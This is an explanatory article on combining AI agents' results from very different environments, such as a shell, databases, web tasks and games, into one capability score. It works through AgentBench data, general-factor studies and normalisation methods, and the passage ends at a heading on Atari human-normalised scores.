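# Combining results from very different environments into one capability score for AI agents

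## What goes into a combined agent score

A composite score for AI agents is a single number computed from an agent's results in several environments. These can have little in common, such as a Linux command line, a shopping website, and a card game. Developers publish composite scores when they announce new models, and analysts use them to rank models and track progress over time.

Three of these scores come up most often. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks commercial models by its Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Developers quote it too, as OpenAI did in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of that model. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models and tests on one scale, and other researchers compare their own scores against it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body,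 computes a similar aggregate score to compare the models it evaluates.

### Agents, environments and harnesses

A large language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program turns that text into actions, carries them out and feeds back the results so the model can take another step. This program, called a harness or, in many papers, a scaffold, also gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 923,158 records from 30 agent benchmarks (standard tests), defines an agent as a model paired with a scaffold. By that definition, the collection contains 745 agents built from 343 models.

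An environment is a setting in which an agent acts over several steps and receives a score. It has a state, such as the files on a machine or the rows of a database, accepts certain actions, and returns observations. A task consists of an instruction and a starting state. After the agent's attempt, one or more checks evaluate the outcome. A check may be a script, a comparison with a stored answer, or a judgment by a second language model or a person. A scoring rule then turns the results into a task score.

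The scoring rule alone can change the score greatly. If an agent passes four of a task's five checks, it scores 0 under a rule that requires every check to pass, 1 under a rule that requires 60% of them, and 0.8 under a plain average. Krsteski and colleagues rescored stored results under different rules and found that an all-or-nothing rule can put task success near zero even where many individual checks pass. One legal benchmark in their collection, HarveyAI-Lab, uses the all-or-nothing rule and has 1,000 tasks and 60,187 checks, about 60 per task. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each check, independently of the others, would complete only 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 4.6%, of 60-check tasks. Real checks on one document are unlikely to be independent, so a real agent with that pass rate would probably do better, but it could still score low on this benchmark when most of its work is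 correct.

The harness can matter as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the agent must work out for itself. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Its best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which is identical for all developers' models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its best score was 99.9% with the other harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Some testers now routinely run both kinds. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench pairs models with a common baseline harness and, where one exists, with the developer's preferred harness. A component score therefore measures the model and harness together, although most published tables list only the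 model's name.

### AgentBench: the worked example

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested 29 language models in eight environments, five of them new and three adapted from earlier work. The results are still useful, though the models are long superseded, because every model has a score in every environment and the weights used to combine the scores are public. A reader can therefore check each step of the calculation by hand.

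| Environment | What the agent does | Metric | Test tasks | Typical rounds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Answers questions and carries out jobs in a Linux shell | Success rate | 144 | 8 |
| Database | Queries and changes tables in SQL, the standard database language | Success rate | 300 | 5 |
| Knowledge graph | Answers questions from a store of some 3 billion linked facts | F1 | 150 | 15 |
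| Digital card game | Commands a team of fish against a programmed opponent | Reward | 20 | 30 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | Reconstructs an odd story by asking yes-or-no questions | Game progress | 50 | 25 |
| House holding | Finds and moves objects in a house described in text | Success rate | 50 | 35 |
| Web shopping | Searches a simulated shop for a product that fits a description | Reward | 200 | 5 |
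| Web browsing | Picks the next action on pages from many websites | Step success rate | 100 | 10 |

All eight metrics run from 0 to 100, which makes them look more alike than they are. Success rate is the share of tasks that the agent solved: the 42.4 that OpenAI's gpt-4 earned in the shell is 61 tasks out of 144. F1 gives credit for partly correct lists. It combines precision *P*, the share of the agent's answers that are right, with recall *R*, the share of the right answers that the agent found:

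F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a question's correct answer is a list of four musical instruments, and the agent names three, two of them correct, then precision (*P*) is 2/3, recall (*R*) is 1/2 and F1 is 4/7, or about 57%. A success rate would count the same answer as a failure.

Other environments give partial credit in different ways. For the puzzles, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) explain in the first version of the paper that the testers break the true story into points and measure the share the agent has recovered when its turns run out. In the shop, the reward reflects how closely the purchase matches the request, so an agent that buys the right shirt in the wrong colour can still earn some of it. *EvoDisco* (2026), a paper on agent memory that uses the same shop, describes this graded score as an addition to plain success or failure. Step success rate counts single actions, so an agent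 can get nine steps out of ten right and still fail to book a flight.

Liu and colleagues describe the card game's metric as a win rate in one place and as a reward in another. A win rate over 20 games could only be a multiple of five percent, but gpt-4 scored 74.5, so the score must include something besides wins.

These are the results for six of the models. The three claude models come from Anthropic, chat-bison-001 from Google, and gpt-4 and text-davinci-002 from OpenAI.

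| Environment | gpt-4 | claude-3 opus | claude-2 | claude-instant | chat-bison-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 42.4 | 22.9 | 18.1 | 16.7 | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| Database | 32.0 | 51.7 | 27.3 | 18.0 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| Knowledge graph | 58.8 | 34.6 | 41.3 | 20.8 | 23.0 | 41.5 |
| Card game | 74.5 | 44.5 | 55.5 | 5.9 | 16.6 | 11.8 |
| Puzzles | 16.6 | 14.3 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
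| House | 78.0 | 70.0 | 54.0 | 30.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| Shopping | 61.1 | 27.9 | 61.4 | 49.7 | 60.5 | 56.3 |
| Browsing | 29.0 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| Overall | 4.01 | 3.11 | 2.49 | 1.60 | 1.39 | 1.25 |

The last row is the composite, a weighted average that gives a point more weight in environments where models generally score low. Text-davinci-002 has the lowest composite of the six models, but it comes second on the knowledge graph and scores twice as high as claude-3 opus on web shopping. Results differ even between the two web environments, with claude-2 scoring highest of the six on shopping and zero on browsing.

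A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the skill the environment is named for. Across all the models, 53.3% of database attempts ended because the model broke the required answer format, and 64.1% of household attempts ended because it issued an action that the environment does not accept. Liu and colleagues attribute such failures mostly to poor instruction following. The database score therefore measures both knowledge of SQL and the ability to follow a format, and for the weaker models it may mostly measure the latter.

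Test size matters as well, since one more solved task raises the database score by a third of a point and the household score by two points. A benchmark's contents can also change under the same name. The 2023 version of the paper lists 177 browsing tasks, while the 2024 version lists 100.

### Shell, web, database and games in 2026

A later version of AgentBench has five environments, in which agents act through structured function calls. In April 2026, the best general-purpose model on Steel.dev's *AgentBench leaderboard* was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 58.9% and is well behind current models. Five smaller models scored higher because researchers at Tsinghua University had trained them on the same environments. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 60.0%, although it is less capable in general than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

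The results table in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra covers current models in all four kinds of environment, though with different tests. A dash marks a score missing from that table.

| Model | Shell: Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Web: BrowseComp | Database: OpenAI's internal migration tasks | Games: ARC-AGI-3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 91.5% | 63.9% | 99.9% | 61.2 |
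| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 90.4% | 42.7% | 7.8% | 60.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | – | 57.8% | – | 65.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5% | 87.4% | 50.3% | – | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 90.8% | – | 30.2% | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.1% | – | – | – | 58.7 |

Agents have improved by much more than the 15 points between gpt-4's 42.4 in the AgentBench shell and GPT-6 Astra's 57.9 on Terminal-Bench, because the newer test is far harder. Comparisons within a column are safer. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's models gained about 21 points in the shell and 21 on database work. Game scores rose even faster. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, its 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 was almost four times the next-best result. GPT-6 Astra then doubled that score on the standard harness and reached 99.9% on OpenAI's own harness. The table uses the 99.9%, so part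 of the 92-point gap to GPT-5.6 Sol may come from the harness.

The web scores hardly moved because there was little room left for improvement. A test is saturated when leading models score so near its maximum that it no longer separates them. BrowseComp is nearly saturated, with four models within 4.1 points of each other. Whether a test is saturated can also depend on the harness. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and the model's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the other one.

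GPT-6 Astra has the highest score in all four environments but ranks fourth of six on the Artificial Analysis index, 0.3 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. The rankings can differ because the index uses a different set of tests, but the index alone doesn't show the large gap between the two models on shell tasks.

Three features of the table limit any combined score built from it. Seven of the 24 environment scores are missing, and only OpenAI's two models have all four. Each score is the maximum at any level of reasoning effort, so one model's row may mix several settings. The database test is private. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a public test of company-scale data-warehouse jobs, has a different leader. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 came first, 7.7 to 10 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra and two other models. Both companies have since released newer models. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached second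 place on the index behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

The units also differ more than they did in AgentBench. ARC-AGI-3 considers both whether an agent finishes and how many actions it needs compared with human players. On the safety tests in OpenAI's announcement, lower scores are better. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which agents run a simulated business, reports money, which has no maximum. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an average of 1.43 million yuan and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 130,000. An average can also hide large differences between runs. GPT-5.5 averaged 702,000 yuan but went bankrupt in two of its five runs.

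### From the table to one number

Reducing such a table to one score takes a series of decisions, each of which limits the next. The first is what the score is for. A score meant to predict usefulness in an office needs different environments from one meant to warn of cyber-attacks. For some purposes, a capability profile, which gives a separate score for each domain, will be more useful than any single score.

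Next, the scores need a common scale, because the same number can mean different things in different environments. In the AgentBench table, 16.6 is both the best puzzle score of the six models and the fourth-best card-game score. The environments also need weights, which means deciding whether 20 card games should count as much as 300 database tasks. The method of combination is a separate choice. A plain average lets claude-2's strong shopping score make up for its zero in browsing, while other methods do not.

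A designer can also use methods other than averaging. Elo ratings, used in chess, rank models by how often one beats another. Item-response models, which come from educational testing, estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. With any method, the designer still has to deal with missing results, tasks that a model refuses to attempt, differences between harnesses, and the chance error in a test of 20 games. Anyone basing a safety decision on the combined score also has to check it first against the domain where a mistake would do the most harm, and decide which separate scores to report beside it.

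## Deciding what the number should measure and whether one number is enough

A composite score is either an index or a trait estimate, and the two look the same in a results table. An index is defined as a combination of its parts, while a trait estimate uses the parts as evidence about something that can't be observed directly, such as a general ability.

The consumer price index is the usual example of the first kind. Statisticians pick a basket of goods, weight each item by what households spend on it, and add up the prices. The prices of bread and rent don't have to rise together, and no hidden quantity has to cause both to rise. Dropping rent would change what the index measures, so statisticians have to justify which goods they include and how they weight them.

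An IQ score is of the second kind. Psychologists treat the answers to vocabulary questions and visual puzzles as effects of an underlying ability, so a person's score should hardly change if the tester swaps the questions for others of the same sort. The designer of such a score needs evidence that the ability exists. The most basic evidence is that people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

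If the score is meant to estimate a single trait, a high correlation between shell scores and database scores supports treating both as measures of that trait. The components of an index don't have to correlate, and including two that always move together mostly counts the same thing twice.

AgentBench's overall score is an index because its designers chose the eight environments and their weights. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a trait estimate despite its name, since Epoch AI designed it to capture a single capability factor.

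### How the purpose decides

Someone tracking progress over several years usually wants a trait estimate, because benchmarks eventually become too easy. Once BrowseComp is saturated, testers will replace it with a harder test, and an index that included it will then measure something different. A trait estimate can remain comparable after the replacement if scores on the old and new tests depend on the same ability.

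Someone choosing a model usually wants a score weighted to match their own work. Suppose a company's agents split their time evenly between databases and web browsing. On AgentBench's environments for those two tasks, claude-3 opus averaged 38.9 and gpt-4 averaged 30.5, although gpt-4 had the higher overall score. The company could use the average of these two environments without assuming that any general ability exists.

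The score's purpose also determines what counts as error. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine agent benchmarks, made by 54 models in 13 harnesses. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 on every benchmark when they ranked fixed pairs of model and harness, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 when they used the same data to rank the models themselves, whatever the harness. A model's good fit with one harness is useful to a buyer who will deploy that pair, but it is noise for someone who wants to know which model is better.

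If a score is meant to flag danger and the harm would come through one domain, such as cyber-attack, it should measure only that domain, because strength or weakness elsewhere is irrelevant.

### What plain adding assumes

Adding up the scores, or averaging them, can look like a way to avoid these choices. Psychologists have argued over whether it is. McNeish and Wolf (2020), in *Thinking Twice About Sum Scores*, pointed out that an unweighted sum corresponds to a particular statistical model, and a strict one. In its general form, the model says that an agent's score in environment *j* is

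*x<sub>j</sub>* = *λ<sub>j</sub>g* + *e<sub>j</sub>*

Here *g* is the agent's general ability, *λ<sub>j</sub>* (the loading) is how strongly scores in that environment respond to it, and *e<sub>j</sub>* (the error) is everything else that affects the score. If the errors in different environments are independent, the best estimate of *g* weights each score in proportion to its loading divided by its error variance. These weights are equal, as in a plain sum, when every environment has the same loading and error variance.

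Agent environments rarely come close to that. AgentBench has 20 card games and 300 database tasks. If each were a win or loss at even odds, the standard error from chance alone would be 11 points for the card-game score and 3 points for the database score. With equal loadings and no other source of error, the best estimate of *g* would give the database score 15 times the weight of the card-game score, whereas a plain average would weight them equally.

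Widaman and Revelle (2023) replied in *Thinking Thrice About Sum Scores* that a sum is a legitimate score whether or not McNeish and Wolf's strict model is true. Weights from a factor model also have a drawback, because they depend on the sample that produced them, and in practice the weighted and unweighted scores often correlate very highly. McNeish responded with *Psychometric Properties of Sum Scores and Factor Scores Differ Even When Their Correlation Is 0.98* (2023).

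The term *e<sub>j</sub>* matters for agent scores because it contains both chance and any skill that helps in only one environment, such as knowing SQL. A designer who wants to estimate a trait treats that skill as error and tries to suppress it, while a designer building an index counts it as part of what they want to measure. Widaman and Revelle's defence therefore works well for an average presented as an index. If the designer presents the average as "overall capability", they are making a claim about *g*, so McNeish and Wolf's objection applies and the equal weights are an assumption that someone should check.

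### The evidence for one dimension

The simplest check is whether different tests rank models in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Among the six AgentBench models in the earlier table, the correlation is 1 between the shell and the household environment, but 0.14 between the shell and web shopping. The average over all 28 pairs of environments is 0.50.

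Epoch AI computed these correlations for the benchmarks in its database, keeping a set in which every pair had at least five models in common. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (One passage of Epoch's write-up swaps these two figures, but its conclusion, that agreement is nearly as high across categories as within them, fits only this reading.)

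Epoch cautions that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, so benchmarks that cover models from a wide range of years correlate more strongly with each other. Time Horizons, from the testing organisation METR, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

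Principal component analysis considers all the tests at once. It treats each model as a point in a space with one axis for every test. If the models that do well on one test do well on all of them, the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the long axis of that cloud, which is the weighted sum of test scores on which the models differ most. The second component is the direction at right angles to the first that captures as much of the remaining spread as possible, and so on.

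Researchers usually report the share of the total variance that lies along the first component. The number of tests affects this share. If *K* standardised tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the first component takes

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

of the variance. Two unrelated tests therefore give 50%, which sounds impressive and means nothing, while ten unrelated tests give 10%. To decide which components are real, researchers often run a parallel analysis: they generate random data of the same shape and keep only the components that are larger than the random ones.

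Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component explained about half the variance. Its twelve largest benchmark weights were all positive, between 0.19 and 0.30, so it looks like general capability. The second component was only borderline in the parallel analysis. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, hence the name "Claudiness", and several OpenAI models scored lowest. Epoch had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models before running the analysis, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

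Factor analysis is closely related to this method. It sets aside the part of each score that no other test shares and looks for a small number of factors behind the rest. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, found a single dominant factor, as did Ilić and Gignac (2024) in a study of 12 benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, found three: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Two more recent papers again favour one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses benchmark results collected by Artificial Analysis, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, uses published scores on short programming problems and on exams in general knowledge, mathematics and science.

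| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić | 1,232 on one leaderboard, 88 on another | The tests on each leaderboard | One factor, 85% of variance |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor, 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First principal component, 90% |

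The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the methods and numbers of tests differ. In human testing, according to Krakauer, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance.

Burnell's three factors are less of an exception than they seem, because the tasks in that study still correlated at 0.56 on average. A model that was good at one task tended to be good at others. The choice of tests also limits which factors an analysis can find, since a factor only appears if several tests share it. Five comprehension tests can reveal a comprehension factor, but with one shell test, one database test and one game, any skill specific to shell work can't be separated from measurement error.

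Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. They adopted a structure with one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, all uncorrelated with each other. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this structure scored 0.95 at telling right from wrong answers that weren't used to fit it, while a single general factor scored 0.90. Six separate factors with no general factor also scored 0.95, but reproduced the correlations between questions less accurately. A general factor therefore explains much of how models perform, but a model's answers on one benchmark also depend on something that the other benchmarks don't measure. The effective sample is smaller than 4,000 because many of the models are modified copies of the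 same few base models.

### What a general factor could be

None of these results establishes that models have a single underlying ability. Krakauer distinguishes the first principal component, which is a statistical summary of a set of scores, from a general ability that causes the scores, although people often use the word "general" for both. Psychologists have disputed for a century whether humans have such an ability. Many separate skills can produce the same correlations if each test draws on several of them, or if they develop together.

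Epoch AI describes two possible worlds for language models. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch treats the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

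The difference matters for a composite agent score when a model has an unusual training history. If benchmark scores correlate only because of developers' training choices, a model's scores on familiar benchmarks are a poor guide to its performance in an environment that its developer ignored or concentrated on. For example, Tsinghua researchers trained small models on AgentBench, and those models beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 there.

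Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is often a proxy for model size. When he explicitly modeled the effect of size on performance in a set of reasoning tasks from the same leaderboard family, the dominant factor disappeared. A general score can still be useful because size is a real cause of better performance, but the factor could weaken in a comparison between models of similar size.

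Release date could also explain the pattern. Krakauer removed the linear trend over time from each benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so newer models being better at everything doesn't explain most of the pattern. But large and small models often come out in the same month, so removing the effect of date doesn't remove the effect of size.

Krakauer also argues, more boldly, that the general factor peaked and then began to break up. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among models released in the following months, and 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when developers began releasing models trained for long reasoning. The last figure rests on four models, and four points can vary in at most three directions, so even random numbers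 would put at least a third of the variance on the first component. Krakauer says there are too few data to confirm a second factor.

He also reports that after removing the first component from the five-test set, the remaining correlations were mostly negative, with a mean of −0.24, and interprets this as specialisation hidden by the general factor. Much of this pattern follows arithmetically from removing the component. When five tests have nearly equal weights in the first component, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, so the mean correlation has to be close to −1/4. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. These were competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59) and school arithmetic with short programming problems (0.53).

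### What this says about agent environments

Most of the tests in these studies are question-and-answer exams. Scores in agent environments may follow a different pattern, and Epoch AI's second component is the first hint that they do. Its four largest positive weights belong to The Agent Company, in which agents work at a simulated firm, OSUniverse and OSWorld, in which they operate a computer's desktop, and the Factorio Learning Environment, in which they build factories in a video game. None of these is among the twelve benchmarks with the largest weights on the first component. So after general capability, the biggest difference between models is largely in how well they do in agent environments compared with exams.

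A four-axis version of the Epoch index from 2026 supports the same conclusion. It gives each model four ability scores instead of one, and the axes that emerged correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicted held-out scores much better than a one-axis version did. But the axes are unstable. Only 6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, and repeated runs produced different axes without extra assumptions, such as that each new release in a family probably improves on the last. Even with those assumptions, four out of ten runs reached a second solution, which differed from the first mainly on the agentic axis.

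Comparisons between exams and agent benchmarks give mixed results. *APTBench* (2025) reports weak and mostly negative correlations between five older exams and a group of agent benchmarks for software, command-line work and customer service. Many models were already close to the maximum on some of those exams, which leaves little variation to correlate. For models from 2026, rankings on *AgentVQA* (2026), a test of the visual understanding that agents need, correlated at 0.67 with rankings on one general visual exam, 0.59 with those on a science exam and 0.44 with those on a test of reading charts. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second on AgentVQA and fifth on the science exam. The correlation was much higher where the content matched, reaching 0.895 between AgentVQA's spatial-planning questions and an interactive environment that tests physical tasks.

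*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. Song and colleagues predicted 14 models' scores on four agent benchmarks from cheap tests that involve no agent. With about 100 well-chosen questions, their predictions for models left out of the fitting were off by less than 4 points on average, and the rank correlation with the real scores was above 0.80. Agent performance evidently depends on much the same skills as answering ordinary test questions. But they selected a separate set of questions, with its own weights, for each agent benchmark, so their method would work even if the four benchmarks required quite different mixtures of skills. Three of the four also concern software repair or testing, so the study provides little evidence about games or databases.

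The closest thing to a test of a general factor among agent environments is Hardy and colleagues' reliability study of nine benchmarks, which include web research, software repair, airline customer service and programming contests. They report Kendall's tau for every pair of benchmarks, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranges from −0.40 to 0.59, with a median of about 0.20. At the median, two benchmarks agree on which of two models is better about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Epoch's median Spearman correlation of 0.73 would correspond to about 77% agreement if the scores followed a bell curve.

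A tau of 0.20 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.30. If every pair of nine tests correlated at 0.30, the first principal component would explain 38% of the variance, compared with 76% if they correlated at 0.73.

Some of this weakness is measurement error. One of the nine benchmarks has only 33 tasks, and most of the harnesses appear on a single benchmark. Hardy and colleagues therefore also estimated how much models differ in general, how much they differ only on particular benchmarks, and how much they differ because of their fit with particular harnesses. Squaring the central estimates gives variances of about 0.61, 0.27 and 0.43, so general differences make up a little under half of the lasting variance between models on one benchmark with one harness. The estimates are imprecise, and the benchmark-specific part could be far smaller or about twice as large.

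These data seem to contain a general component, and it is useful. Hardy and colleagues extracted it and ranked models by it. The average rank correlation (tau) between that ranking and four outside agent benchmarks was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a ranking based on a plain average of the scores. Each comparison involved between 6 and 20 models, too few to establish the advantage on any one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues do not claim that the result proves agent capability is one-dimensional.

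Scores on different safety tests for agents correlate even more weakly. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of such tests, reports a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks, and a rank-based analysis finds no factor that stands out from random data. A single "agent safety" score would therefore have to be an index, and whoever builds it would have to justify each component.

Factor analysis can also describe how agents behave rather than how well they perform. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to records of agents at work and finds six factors, two for how agents organise their steps and four for how they write. One factor separates models that analyse each observation at length from models that go straight from one tool call to the next. Two agents could differ widely on that factor and still have the same success rate.

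### Why models of one generation can differ widely

Even when there is a strong general factor across all models, the few models a buyer is considering can differ greatly, because a correlation depends on the range of models as well as on the tests.

Suppose that a model's score in each of two environments is its general ability plus a skill specific to that environment. Across all the models of several years, general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points, and each specific skill has one of 8. The correlation between the environments is then

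20² / (20² + 8²) = 400 / 464 ≈ 0.86

Now take only the leading models of one year, whose general abilities are much closer together, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The specific skills vary as much as before, and the correlation becomes

4² / (4² + 8²) = 16 / 80 = 0.20

The environments are the same for the leaders as for all models, and in both groups the gap between a model's two scores has a standard deviation of about 11 points. That is small compared with the differences in general ability among all models, but larger than the differences among the leaders.

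The AgentBench table has the same pattern on a small scale. GPT-4 ranked first or second among the six models in every environment. Without it, the average rank correlation between environments falls from 0.50 to 0.23, so more than half of the apparent agreement came from one model that was well ahead of the rest.

In the 2026 table, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are likewise 2.2 points apart on the Artificial Analysis index but 15 points apart in the shell. An average can also fail to reflect a specialised skill. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* includes a test in which models complete abstract visual patterns. Scores on this test had a correlation of 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract puzzles, across six models, but a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks.

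One number is therefore often enough to place a model within several years of progress, but much less often enough to choose between the current leading models. To check which situation applies, a designer can recompute the correlations using only the models that the score has to separate. This usually leaves few models, so the result can be badly wrong. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, for example, two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18.

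## Putting scores from different environments on a common scale

Before combining scores, a designer has to convert them to comparable units, which is called normalisation. Every method treats certain differences between scores as equal, and the choice of method can change which model ranks highest.

The simplest option is to leave percentages as they are, but this assumes that one point means the same in every environment, which is a poor assumption for AgentBench. Across its 29 models, web shopping scores ranged from 0.3 to 64.1 and puzzle scores from 0 to 16.6, so in a plain average the largest lead on the puzzles counts about a quarter as much as the largest lead in shopping. Liu and colleagues rejected plain averaging because environments with generally high scores would overshadow the rest. Raw scores also cannot be meaningfully averaged when one environment is scored in percentages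 and another in money.

### Scaling by the scores of other models

Designers often base the scale on the tested models' scores. In the formulas below, *x* is one model's score in one environment, and the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation are calculated from the scores of all the models tested in that environment.

| Method | Formula | What it makes equal across environments |
|---|---|---|
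| Minimum-to-maximum scaling | (*x* − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) | The distance from the worst score to the best |
| Division by the mean | *x* / mean | The average score |
| z-score | (*x* − mean) / standard deviation | The average score and the typical spread around it |

Minimum-to-maximum scaling assumes that the best and worst models are equally far apart in ability in every environment. The scale depends on only two models' scores, so one unusual result can compress all the others into a narrow range. Dividing by the mean assumes that zero is a true zero and that twice the average is equally impressive in every environment. It breaks down when the mean is close to zero or negative, as it could be in a business simulation where agents lose money. Z-scores work with negative numbers, but they assume that differences in spread between environments come from the tests rather than from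 the models' abilities. If models differ more in ability at card games than at browsing, z-scores remove that difference.

All three methods also make a model's score depend on which other models were tested. Among the models that Liu and colleagues tested first, the best database score was 36.7, and gpt-4's 32.0 would have been 0.87 on a minimum-to-maximum scale. After they added claude-3 opus, which scored 51.7, the same 32.0 would have been 0.62. Their own method divides scores by the mean, and they avoided this problem by fixing the means before they added the newer models.

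Rescaling is more of a problem when a test is nearly saturated, as BrowseComp is. The four models with BrowseComp scores in OpenAI's table span only 4.1 points on that test and 20.6 on the shell test, but each range is about 2.6 standard deviations. Z-scores, like minimum-to-maximum scaling, would therefore give the small BrowseComp differences as much weight as the large shell differences, even if the BrowseComp differences were mostly due to chance.

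### Three methods on the same AgentBench results

The table below shows each model's eight AgentBench scores averaged in four ways. The column for division by the mean gives the published overall score, and the last two columns use all 29 models as the reference group. Claude v1.3 is an Anthropic model that preceded claude-2.

| Model | Raw average | Divided by the mean | Minimum-to-maximum | z-score |
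|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-2 | 33.3 | 2.49 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| claude v1.3 | 32.3 | 2.44 | 0.60 | 1.04 |
| chat-bison-001 | 20.5 | 1.39 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| text-davinci-002 | 20.0 | 1.25 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| claude-instant | 19.7 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Claude-instant ranks last on raw scores but third with any of the other methods, mostly because of the puzzles, where it scored 12.6 and chat-bison-001 scored 4.4. In a raw average, that lead counts as 8.2 points. When each score is divided by the mean for its environment, which is 3.5 for the puzzles, the lead counts as much as a 72-point lead in web shopping, more than the gap between the best and worst web shopping scores.

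The two models at the top swap places for a different reason. Claude-2 leads claude v1.3 by 14.6 points in the card game and trails it by 25 in browsing. The mean scores in these environments are almost the same, 12.0 and 11.6, so dividing by the mean leaves the browsing gap less than twice the card-game gap. But the highest card-game score was 74.5, while no model scored above 29 in browsing. The other two methods adjust for this difference and make the browsing gap more than four times the card-game gap, which is enough to put claude v1.3 ahead.

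Neither order is the correct one. Someone who regards claude-2's zero in browsing as a serious weakness might prefer a z-score, but that is a judgment about what matters, and the choice of formula builds it into the score implicitly.

### Dividing by a baseline agent

Comparing every result with one fixed agent removes the dependence on the other models. Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *1GC-7RC*, did this for seven machine-learning tasks in which coding agents train small models on a single graphics card. The metrics are quite different, and for two of them lower is better. With *s* for the agent's score and *b* for the score of a simple training script, the improvement on a task is

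(*s* − *b*) / *b* if higher is better, and (*b* − *s*) / *b* if lower is better.

The aggregate is the mean percentage improvement on the baseline over the seven tasks. This assumes that a 10% improvement is equally hard to achieve on every task, but the baseline accuracies differ widely. The baseline script for image classification is 34.3% accurate, so a perfect agent would improve on it by 192%. The script for tabular data is 80.6% accurate, which leaves room for an improvement of only 24%. The first task can therefore raise the aggregate about eight times as much as the second.

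The result also depends on whether the benchmark reports accuracy or errors. An agent that raises accuracy on the tabular data from 80.6% to 90.3% has improved by 12%. Measured by errors, which fall from 19.4% to 9.7%, the same agent has improved by 50%. If the baseline agent scores zero, the formula is undefined because it divides by the baseline score.

### Human-normalised scores on Atari games

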